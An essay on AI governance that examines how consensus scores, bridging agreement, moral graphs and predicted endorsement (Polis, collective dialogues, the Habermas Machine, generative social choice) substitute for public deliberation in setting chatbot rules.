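# Agreement scores in place of public deliberation when AI governance is scaled up

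## Why a fair procedure matters and why AI outruns it

In public deliberation, the people a decision will affect learn about the question, argue it through with one another and reach a judgment. Governments have used it for electoral reform, abortion law and nuclear power. Researchers and AI companies now want something like it for AI systems, because these systems make millions of choices that depend on values as well as facts. A citizens' assembly cannot meet for every choice, so many proposals replace deliberation with a measure of agreement, such as the share of people who approve of an answer.

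A good small test case is whether a chatbot should volunteer its own view on a contested political question. If someone asks it to explain a dispute over abortion law, it could set out the main positions and stop there, or add which one it finds more convincing. One user might welcome the candour and prefer a declared leaning to a hidden one. Another might object that a single company's product would then repeat one opinion in an enormous number of private conversations. Both have a point, but nobody can leave the question open, because the chatbot will either give its view or withhold it.

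### What makes a decision legitimate

If an AI company's executives privately decided to forbid their chatbot to volunteer opinions, users could complain that nobody consulted them, even if no one could have written a better rule. Their complaint would concern procedural legitimacy, the standing a decision has because of how people made it, whatever its content. A fairly run assembly might choose a worse rule, but that rule would have an authority over people that the executives' rule lacks. Political philosophers similarly distinguish the legitimacy of states from their quality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy requires less than justice does.

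Perceived legitimacy is how fair or acceptable people say a procedure is, and researchers usually measure it by survey. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its subjects believed in it. This is a shaky standard, since people can trust a sham consultation or call a fair vote rigged because they lost. But perceived legitimacy matters a good deal in practice. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which citizens accept even unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. Because this acceptance depends on belief, a good imitation of a fair process might win it too, so a high survey score cannot by itself show that the process deserved it.

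Philosophers disagree about whether procedure matters in its own right. Democratic instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson and Steven Wall judge institutions by their results, and they see no loss of legitimacy in using another method if it gives better results. The best-known argument that voting gives good results is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that there are two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the correct one. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its advantage grows with the number of voters. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. An instrumentalist who accepts this argument should have no objection in principle to a statistic that is right even more often. The argument is weakest in assuming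 that one option is correct, because it is far from obvious what would make an answer about a chatbot's political opinions correct, apart from people having settled on it.

Pure proceduralists argue that citizens share no standard for ranking outcomes, so only a fair procedure can make a decision legitimate. David Estlund pointed out that flipping a coin is also fair. If fairness were enough, AI companies could legitimately make decisions by coin toss.

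Proceduralists have answered by naming what a coin flip lacks. Thomas Christiano says it lacks the public treatment of people as equals. Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2012), asks for epistemic as well as political fairness, which means roughly that no one's claim to knowledge is exempt from scrutiny. Cristina Lafont's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, bears most directly on agreement scores. She objects to theories that treat citizens as sources of information for finding a correct answer, and holds that citizens owe one another a justification. A survey firm can collect a woman's opinion without owing her anything afterwards. All three replies move the argument from fairness in general to what the procedure contains.

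### How a deliberative procedure runs

A deliberative procedure, at its best, has six features that a number need not have:

- The agenda is open. Members can object that the question is badly put, for instance because the answer should depend on the user's age.
- People exchange reasons. McKinney and Chwalisz, in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), count this among the two main requirements of deliberation; the other is that citizens listen to each other attentively and respectfully.
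- Members can change their minds, and have enough time and evidence to do so.
- Everyone has equal standing, which usually takes work. Trained facilitators keep confident speakers from taking over.
- Somebody answers for the decision, by name and in public.
- There is a way to reopen it when circumstances change or the decision turns out badly.

Such a procedure usually takes place in a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. The fullest description is Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which sorts 289 cases into twelve types. The more careful ones begin with a civic lottery, in which organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draw from those who accept until the group resembles the population. In a citizens'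 assembly, the most elaborate type, members hear experts, stakeholders and affected groups in person, and can often ask for further witnesses. They weigh the options in facilitated discussion and vote on recommendations, most commonly by majority, and a minority report often records the dissent. The government then has to reply. In Ireland, an assembly of 100 citizens considered five subjects, including abortion, between 2016 and 2018, and the government called a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause in response to its recommendations.

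Few processes have all six features. Most of those in the OECD's collection were one-off events, so whoever commissioned them decides whether to reopen an issue. The German-speaking region of Belgium, by contrast, has a permanent citizens' body that can set the agenda and start new panels.

A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members fill in a questionnaire before and after they receive balanced information, discuss it in moderated small groups and question experts in plenary sessions. James Fishkin developed the format at Stanford in 1988. It produces a set of opinions and opinion changes but no jointly written recommendation, and Česnulaitytė notes that the rigid design leaves participants no room to influence the process. So the deliberative poll already gives up an open agenda to produce a number, but that number records what people thought after they had heard the other side.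 In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens, over three days, whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and followed their recommendation.

The averages below combine her figures on size and length with the costs that Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, compiled for the same OECD report.

| Format | Participants | Meeting time | First to last meeting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | about €1.8 million |
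| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | about €67,000 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 days | 2 weeks | no figure |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | consecutive days | no figure |

The data stop in October 2019, and only six cases qualified as full assemblies, so the top row is a rough guide. Some recent deliberative polls have involved thousands of people. Preparation takes additional time. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, advises organisers to allow at least two months to secure a commitment and design the process, and says the lottery can take another two months. Its budgets start at about $26,000 for a small local assembly.

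### The mismatch of scale and speed

Public authorities ran about 25 such processes a year between 2016 and 2019, according to the OECD. If a chatbot had a billion weekly users and one in a thousand of them raised a contested political question in a given week, there would be a million occasions that week on which it either volunteered a view or held back. At that rate, there would be about 47 million between the first and last meetings of an average assembly.

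Citizens do not need an assembly for every answer. They could deliberate once, adopt a rule, and leave the model to apply it, much as legislatures leave officials to apply statutes. This shrinks the problem a great deal, but applying the rule still requires judgments that the assembly has not made. For example, a rule against volunteering views on contested political questions leaves open whether the safety of a vaccine counts as contested, or the result of an election that the loser disputes. It also leaves open whether a chatbot volunteers a view when it lists three arguments for one side and one for the other. Someone or something has to settle these questions within seconds in each conversation, and the answers together form a policy that no assembly has seen. Developers also replace their models faster than an assembly can finish its work, so citizens may end up deliberating about the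 behaviour of a system that is no longer on the market.

McKinney and Chwalisz distinguish "scaling out", which means bringing more people into one process, from "scaling across", which means running more processes on more decisions. Much of the enthusiasm for AI in deliberation is about scaling out. The difficulty in AI governance is mainly scaling across, because there are many rules to deliberate on, and adding people to the deliberation on one rule doesn't cover the others.

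Enríquez and colleagues think AI can help with much of the work surrounding deliberation. Language models can summarise thousands of contributions, translate between participants and moderate their exchanges, and the cost of running such models has fallen by roughly a factor of ten a year for work of equal quality. Without such help, they argue, societies keep facing a choice between "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". But they think the deliberation itself has to be slow, because people need time to understand other perspectives and revise their own beliefs. Rushing this would lose the change in preferences that, in their view, gives deliberation its value. They would also keep AI at a distance from the formal decision.

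### Three proposals and the agreement proxy

Other researchers and companies go further and propose substitutes for the public or its meetings. One is the simulated public, a set of language-model personas meant to answer or deliberate as a population would, at any hour and on any question. Another is audit sampling, in which people check a small random share of an AI system's decisions and infer the quality of the rest. A third is the AI constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train or steer a model and can revise using public input. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec.

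The case for all three stand-ins is stronger than it may look. If the public cannot deliberate on most of what a chatbot does, company executives will probably decide it privately. A stand-in that provides even a little information about what people want may improve on that.

In all the proposals, a quantity tends to replace a procedure at some point. An agreement proxy is any measured quantity of agreement that someone uses in place of a decision procedure. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes where such quantities come from. Online platforms for mass deliberation let participants propose ideas and react to other people's. The reactions form a table with a row for each participant *i* and a column for each idea *p*. The entry *A*<sub>ip</sub> is 1 if the participant approves of the idea, 0 if not, and a star if the platform has no answer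 from that person. Most entries will be stars, because nobody can read every idea.

Suppose one of the ideas is "a chatbot should never volunteer a view on a contested political question". A thousand people take part, 200 of them see the statement, and 150 of those approve. The approval rate, the share of people asked who accept an outcome or a process, is 75%. A consensus score measures how widely the statement is supported across opinion groups, so it would be low if the 150 all came from one camp. Predicted endorsement is a model's forecast of whether people would approve something they have not been asked about. Here it fills in the missing votes of the 800 people who did not see the statement with guesses. A precursor in philosophy is hypothetical consent, which rests on what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

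Grossi treats the table as one step in a loop. The platform shows participants a summary of their reactions, they respond with new ideas, and the exchange continues. Used this way, the numbers help people deliberate, and the agenda stays open. They become a proxy when a developer takes the 75% out of the loop and acts on it as the public's decision. Doing so discards the reasons of the 150 and any chance that the 50 might have persuaded them. If the developer then trains a model towards a higher percentage, Goodhart's law also applies: a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure.

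Pollsters and their critics had this argument some eighty years ago. George Gallup, the founder of the modern American poll, believed that polls could help "speed up the process of democracy", as quoted in Pearson's *Roots of Public Opinion Research*. He and Saul Rae defended polling in *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), but they also cautioned that later generations would need to evaluate it afresh, as Bowman recalls in *Knowing the Public Mind*. Gallup hoped for something like a New England town meeting on a national scale, according to WorldHistory.us, and for a counterweight to lobbyists. The sociologist Herbert Blumer replied in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948) that polls do not capture public opinion at all, even if every respondent answers truthfully. He argued that pollsters sample individuals and count them alike, whereas public opinion forms between organised groups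 of very unequal influence and matters only when it reaches those who have to act on it. A legislator reading a poll cannot tell whether an answer came from an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, or whether it reflects a settled conviction or a passing mood. A democrat could reply that ignoring the archbishop's rank is just what Gallup wanted, and Blumer himself set aside whether influence ought to work as it does. His objection to how some pollsters defined public opinion is harder to answer. They held that it is whatever polls measure, and Blumer replied that they could not then claim to be studying public opinion in the ordinary sense. The same objection would apply to an AI company that defined public agreement as whatever its consensus score measures.

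## Turning public votes into a consensus score

Polis, an open-source website for large public consultations, already computes a consensus score that an AI company could use for its chatbot, and the formula is public. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used Polis, and Anthropic used it to gather principles for an AI constitution in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants in a Polis conversation usually write most of the statements that everyone votes on, unlike in a poll, where the pollster writes all the questions.

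### From short statements to opinion groups

If the company uses Polis to ask the public whether its chatbot should volunteer political opinions, it first writes a short introduction and some opening statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median organiser started with 23 statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who develop the platform, left out replies to make it harder for individuals to pull a conversation off topic (*Polis*, 2021).

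One participant might write "a chatbot should treat all political views with respect". Another might write "a chatbot should never volunteer a view on a contested political question". As votes come in, the software goes through five steps:

1. It enters the votes in the kind of table that Grossi describes. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It removes participants who have voted fewer than seven times, and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
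3. It turns the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together. The technique, principal component analysis, finds the two directions along which participants' votes differ most.
4. It sorts the people on the map into two to five opinion groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres. It keeps whichever number of groups gives the most compact and best separated ones.
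5. It scores each statement by its support across the groups, and the organiser can rank the statements by this score.

Because the software never analyses the wording of statements, it worked in Chinese without changes when Taiwanese organisers used it in 2015 to consult the public about Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed the unclear, irrelevant and repetitive ones, leaving 98. The 1,238 sufficiently active participants fell into two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against.

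### Scoring a statement

Small and colleagues call their score group-aware consensus, and later writers usually call it group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds one to the number of people who agreed and divides by the number who voted plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = ∏<sub>groups</sub> (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding one to the agreements and two to the votes keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme result. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the group contributes 0.75 instead of 1. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement.

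Suppose 100 people vote on both chatbot statements and the software finds a group of 80 and a group of 20. If 72 people in the large group and 8 in the small one support the rule against volunteering views, its score is 73/82 × 9/22, or about 0.36.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall approval | Score with two groups | Score with the groups merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
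| Treat all political views with respect | 76 | 19 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Never volunteer a view on a contested political question | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The statement about respect wins easily, but the company could adopt it without deciding whether its chatbot should volunteer opinions. Statements that leave such questions open have an advantage under this formula because hardly anyone in any group has a reason to vote against them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that the statements at the top of such rankings are often vague or vapid. One of their examples, from Anthropic's experiment, is an instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities.

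They were promoting a rival method and picked their own examples, and the Taiwanese results are more encouraging. One of the most widely supported statements was that UberX drivers should have liability insurance covering their passengers, which a regulator could enforce. Wording also mattered. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The two groups were still divided over Uber itself, and the opponents' most distinctive statement called for shutting UberX down immediately.

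The Taiwanese organisers could deal with the remaining disagreements because they took the Polis results into face-to-face meetings before anyone wrote a law. Grossi counts Polis among the platforms that collect people's views and leave the decision to others. A company that trained its chatbot directly on the highest-scoring statements would skip the stage at which people work through the question that divides them.

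### How the grouping changes the score

The last column of the table shows the scores if the software puts all 100 people in a single group. The score of the rule against volunteering views more than doubles, even though no votes have changed. Polis never chooses fewer than two groups, so this exact case would not arise, but in a larger conversation the software could easily absorb 20 dissenters into a bigger group.

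The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores about 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five. An organiser therefore cannot apply a single pass mark, say 0.7, to every conversation.

The groups depend partly on how the software calculates them, not only on the public's views. Polis updates its map continually and starts each update from the previous one, so the final groups can depend on the order in which the votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone. His number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations, and was higher in 33 and lower in 9. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, and there may be no correct number. The map also leaves out much of the variation in people's votes. In the Uber conversation, its two dimensions captured about 28% of it.

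The score also depends on which statements people see. Polis picks the next statement at random but gives more weight to statements that have attracted agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone has disagreed with, other things being equal. A bug disabled this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers also have a large influence because they can reject statements that participants submit. In Gelauff's data, they rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, although the median conversation's rate was lower, between 14% and 30%. The rejected statements had drawn more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement, so organisers were probably removing confusing or irrelevant statements more often than unpopular ones.

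### The case for scoring across groups

An organiser who looked only at overall approval would see 80% support for the rule against volunteering views and might well adopt it, without noticing that 12 of the 20 people in the smaller group had declined to support it. The group-informed score makes this hard to miss. Small and colleagues designed it partly to protect minorities from a tyranny of the majority.

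The protection comes from giving people in small groups more weight. One more dissenter in the group of 20 would lower the score of the statement about respect by 0.043, while one more in the group of 80 would lower it by 0.011. Someone who wants every vote to count equally may dislike this, but many democracies accept something similar when they require a constitutional amendment to win in most regions as well as in the country as a whole. They do so for a similar reason, which is that a majority that never needs the minority's votes has little reason to listen to it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

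Polis also reports which statements best distinguish each group from everyone else. In the example, members of the large group are about 2.2 times as likely to accept the rule as members of the small one. The organiser of a citizens' assembly could show the assembly this difference and ask what the 12 objected to. Using a low score to start a deliberation in this way is better than using it for a ranking.

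a better use for it than a ranking.

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a town deeply divided over national politics. About 2,000 of its 65,000 residents took part and found common ground on local matters such as traffic and internet access. According to the paper, a successful conversation requires dozens of hours of human analysis, so even the platform's developers do not expect anyone to learn the public's view from a score alone.

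The score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group. If three wheelchair users among the 100 participants vote like the others on most statements, the software will place them in one of the larger groups, and their objection to a particular statement will barely affect its score. The score can also screen out bad rules without identifying a good one. If the groups split over whether a chatbot should volunteer views, a rule allowing it and a rule forbidding it may both score badly, which leaves the choice to the company.

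Polis partly preserves the open agenda of a deliberative procedure, since participants can add statements. The score doesn't record the reasons for their votes. If one person accepts the rule because they distrust AI companies and another because they find political chatbots tedious, their votes look the same. People also have little opportunity to change their minds. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the exercise "a minimally reflective process", and in Gelauff's data a typical first visit lasted about four minutes. Only 8.5% of participants demonstrably returned for a second visit.

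### Bridging agreement in collective dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues designed a process in which people learn about an issue before they judge it (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). The team ran it three times with members of the US public, to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people.

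A run began on Remesh, a platform for text-based group dialogue where Konya worked. A few hundred participants received information about the issue, answered open questions and evaluated one another's answers. The team picked the answers with the highest bridging agreement, GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses, and the facilitators chose which clauses to keep. Experts then revised the draft, a second group of citizens commented on it, and a larger sample voted on the final version.

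The team used a "max-min" form of bridging agreement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) defines a consensus measure of this kind, which scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least and then selects the statement with the highest score. In the chatbot example, the statement about respect would score 95% and the rule against volunteering views would score 40%. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 90% however many groups there are, which avoids one weakness of the Polis formula.

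Konya and colleagues also grouped people differently, using demographic segments such as age, gender and religion. Anyone can check these segments, and they do not shift as votes arrive. But people of the same age or religion often disagree. If the 20 people in the smaller opinion group were spread evenly across the demographic segments, about 80% of each segment would approve of the rule. Its bridging agreement would then be 80% instead of 40%, and the score would no longer reflect the smaller group's dissent.

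The main result was 75–81% overall support for the final guidelines, with 70–75% support even in the least favourable demographic group. That is impressive for such contentious subjects, and it rules out the possibility that, say, one religious group was overridden. But roughly a fifth to a quarter of the public did not support the guidelines, and the demographic figures cannot show whether these people shared a serious objection.

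People also judge each answer separately, so they never have to choose between conflicting answers, whereas an assembly would have to. In the vaccine dialogue results that the paper reproduces, 55% agreed that the AI should steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals, and 55% agreed that it should be honest about the debate and provide sources for all viewpoints. If these figures are taken at face value, at least a tenth of participants agreed with both, though Remesh infers most such votes from a small number of real ones.

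The full process preserves more of deliberation than Polis does, because participants learn about the issue and the team collects their reasons for and against the policy. But the percentages leave out those reasons, and they do not require an AI company to adopt the guidelines or explain why it won't.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues think bridging has a more serious fault than vagueness. Because it selects what everyone already accepts, it will settle on the middle of current opinion. People's values can improve as they learn, so the researchers want to find the values that people would regard as wiser than their own.

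The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about what to do about a possible abortion. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about the personal experience behind it. It then summarised each participant's answer on a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

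The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. A value ranks highly if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values. There is some evidence that the ranking reflects relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by participants who had had an abortion or considered one, rose in the ranking as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is an advantage over a consensus score, though the evidence covers only one value in one scenario.

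According to the abstract, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. But the representation question that the paper quotes is whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Someone could say yes without thinking the final graph represented them.

The main text describes a narrower fairness question than the abstract does. Participants saw their own value next to two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether its position was fair. An appendix defines the 89% in a third way, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one over their own. A participant who says her value is fairly placed among three has not judged the whole graph of 85 values or endorsed another value over her own.

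The researchers also ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, and the moral graph got better ratings on every relevant question. All of these ratings measure perceived legitimacy. People may feel well represented after 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, regardless of what happens to their answers afterwards.

The moral graph comes closer than a vote to recording people's reasons, because a values card describes what a person would pay attention to in a particular situation. But participants never argue with one another. They see other people's values through cards and stories, and GPT-4 writes the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A majority may therefore be responding to a persuasive story, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also leave out conflicts they cannot resolve, which they estimate at about 4% of the total.

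One published interview shows how a disagreement can disappear. A Christian participant wrote that abortion was murder, and the chatbot eventually offered her a card about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow what she considered false religions. The chatbot assured her that the card would not apply to all users, although the researchers were collecting cards to build a training target for a general chatbot. She accepted the card for fellow Christians only. In an assembly, she could have raised her objection with the other members, who would have had to answer it or outvote her openly.

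## Predicting what people would endorse

Remesh already infers most of the votes behind its percentages, but a language model can also forecast how people would vote on a statement written after they took part. With good enough forecasts, a company could draft a hundred rules about when its chatbot may volunteer a political opinion and pick the most acceptable one without asking anyone to read all hundred. The value of this predicted endorsement would depend on how often the forecasts are right and whether anyone checks them.

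### Learning to predict a rating

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. The researchers put UK residents into small groups and asked each person to write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions.

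A second model then scored the drafts. It was a reward model, which learns to predict a person's ratings. Given the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, it returned a number for how likely that participant was to agree with the draft. The researchers trained it on ratings from about 1,500 people, each of whom had scored six statements on a seven-point scale. It learned to predict, from what a person had written, which of two statements that person had rated higher.

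To turn the individual predictions into a group choice, the researchers used a social welfare function, a formula from economics:

W = [ (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub><sup>1−α</sup> ]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted agreement of person *i*, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how much the least satisfied people count. If α is 0, the formula gives the average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose five people discuss the chatbot and the reward model predicts these ratings out of seven:

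| Draft rule | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never volunteer a view on a contested political question | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Volunteer a view only if the user has switched that option on | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first rule has the higher average score, but the second rule's lowest score is higher, so whoever sets α decides how much one strong objection matters. In the experiments, though, the choice of α made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. This may be because 16 drafts by one model, all based on the same few opinions, are too similar for the formula to matter much.

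More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the winning statements to those of a model that had only received instructions or examples. In 65% of cases, they also preferred the system's best statements to the best opinion from another group member, although the writers of those opinions had not been trying to find a consensus. The forecasts were only partly responsible for these results. Scoring raised agreement compared with a version of the system that wrote one statement and skipped the scoring, but training the model to write better statements had raised it about three times as much.

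In the most informative test, the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions. These people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did, but rated their quality about the same. So the system was fitting its statements to particular people rather than just writing well. This is also a reason for caution about applying a small group's consensus to millions of others, since even people in the same discussion agreed less when the system had not read their opinions.

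### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers went on to build the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give the number of drafts at each stage. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on each question:

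1. Participants privately write their opinions and usually their reasons, in about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The software runs an election on the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. Separate runs of steps 2 to 4 produce four finalists.
5. The participants read and rank the four finalists, and a second election, this time with real votes, picks the group's statement.
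6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The software drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs and prevents identical drafts from splitting the vote.

At step 3, the forecast replaces the participant's own ranking of the drafts. To rank every draft herself, she would have to read 64 statements, or roughly 8,000 words, in the first round of a single question. Instead she reads four, and the software discards the other 60 based partly on predictions of how she would rank them. If the reward model predicts her preferences wrongly, the statement she would have liked best may be among the 60, and she will never know. But she still votes on the finalists, and her critique can lead to drafts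 that nobody had considered.

### Results with real groups

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing site. In the comparison with human mediators, one randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups wrote a group statement for the other five. These mediators received training and earned a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

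That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the system would do against a professional mediator. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. The paper's summary adds that judges rated them higher for perceived fairness, but the main text reports no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the software takes seconds and a human mediator takes several minutes.

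The critiques improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original 64–68% of the time. To test whether they just preferred whatever came later, the researchers gave another 245 people second-round statements written with and without the critiques. People ranked the ones that used the critiques higher. This is good evidence that what people write adds something the first forecast lacks.

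To measure division, the researchers asked participants before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position, such as "taxes are too high". They subtracted the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one such change in every five discussions. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

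Reading other people's views does not seem to explain the change. In 75 further groups, participants rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and they remained as divided as before. However, the benefit may come from mediation in general, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The researchers estimated how much minority and majority opinions had contributed to the group statements by converting both opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so objecting in writing gave them more than their proportional share of the text. Yet people tended to move towards the majority position. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of discussions,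 and the minority in 20–26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the wording while losing supporters. This may be fair, since persuasion is part of deliberation, but a high weight in the text doesn't show that the minority got what it wanted.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises civic lotteries, had recruited to resemble the UK population, and division fell again. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but the participants met for three hours in total and heard no experts. The assemblies in the OECD's collection lasted almost 19 days on average.

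Critics have mostly questioned the aim of the system. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The participants never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may deprive people of the chance to build relationships. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three further critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion rather than as the aim of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that such technical fixes take the politics out of public decisions.

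Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider it the result of a fair process. This is a reasonable defence of the statements as summaries, but it makes high endorsement ambiguous, because one participant may support the policy in the statement while another only thinks it reports the discussion accurately. A company that wanted a rule for its chatbot would need to know which of these each endorsement meant.

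### Guarantees and the predictions behind them

The Habermas Machine gave minorities fair weight on average, but that does not protect the minority in any particular group. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have tried to provide guarantees that hold in every case.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, start from the idea that a divided public may need several statements instead of one. They assume that a language model can answer two kinds of query perfectly: how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and which of all possible statements a group of a given size would rate most highly. With 100 people and room for five statements, their algorithm searches for a statement that a group of 20 would rate as highly as possible, matches those 20 people to it, and repeats this with the rest.

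The resulting list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If at least 20 people would all rate some statement six out of seven or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement that he or she rates that highly. This applies to every such group. If 50 people would all rate the same statement that highly, at most 19 of them can be matched to statements they rate below six, because 20 would form a group that violates the condition. The condition also covers statements that nobody has written yet, which no ranking of submitted statements can do.

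The proof holds only for a model that never errs, so the researchers tested the method on people. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents, produced five statements and showed them to 100 new people. They then matched the new participants to the statements in equal blocs, and 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, while only one felt less than "well" represented. That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but each participant judged how well one statement captured their own view, and the five statements could contradict one another. A company could use such a list to learn what the public thinks about opinionated chatbots, but it would still have to choose a rule.

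The original guarantee fails if the model's answers are imperfect, as Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) note in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*. They prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. It assumes that every predicted rating is within some distance β of the true one and that the model's statements are close to the best available. The algorithm then still protects groups, but a group has a valid complaint only if it is larger than before or would gain more from a different statement. The protection weakens gradually as the errors grow.

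This is more realistic, but β has to cover the error for every person and every statement. A model that predicts most people almost perfectly but is badly wrong about a few has a large β, which weakens the guarantee for everybody. The algorithm doesn't need the size of the errors to run, so only a comparison with real ratings can show how much protection the guarantee gives.

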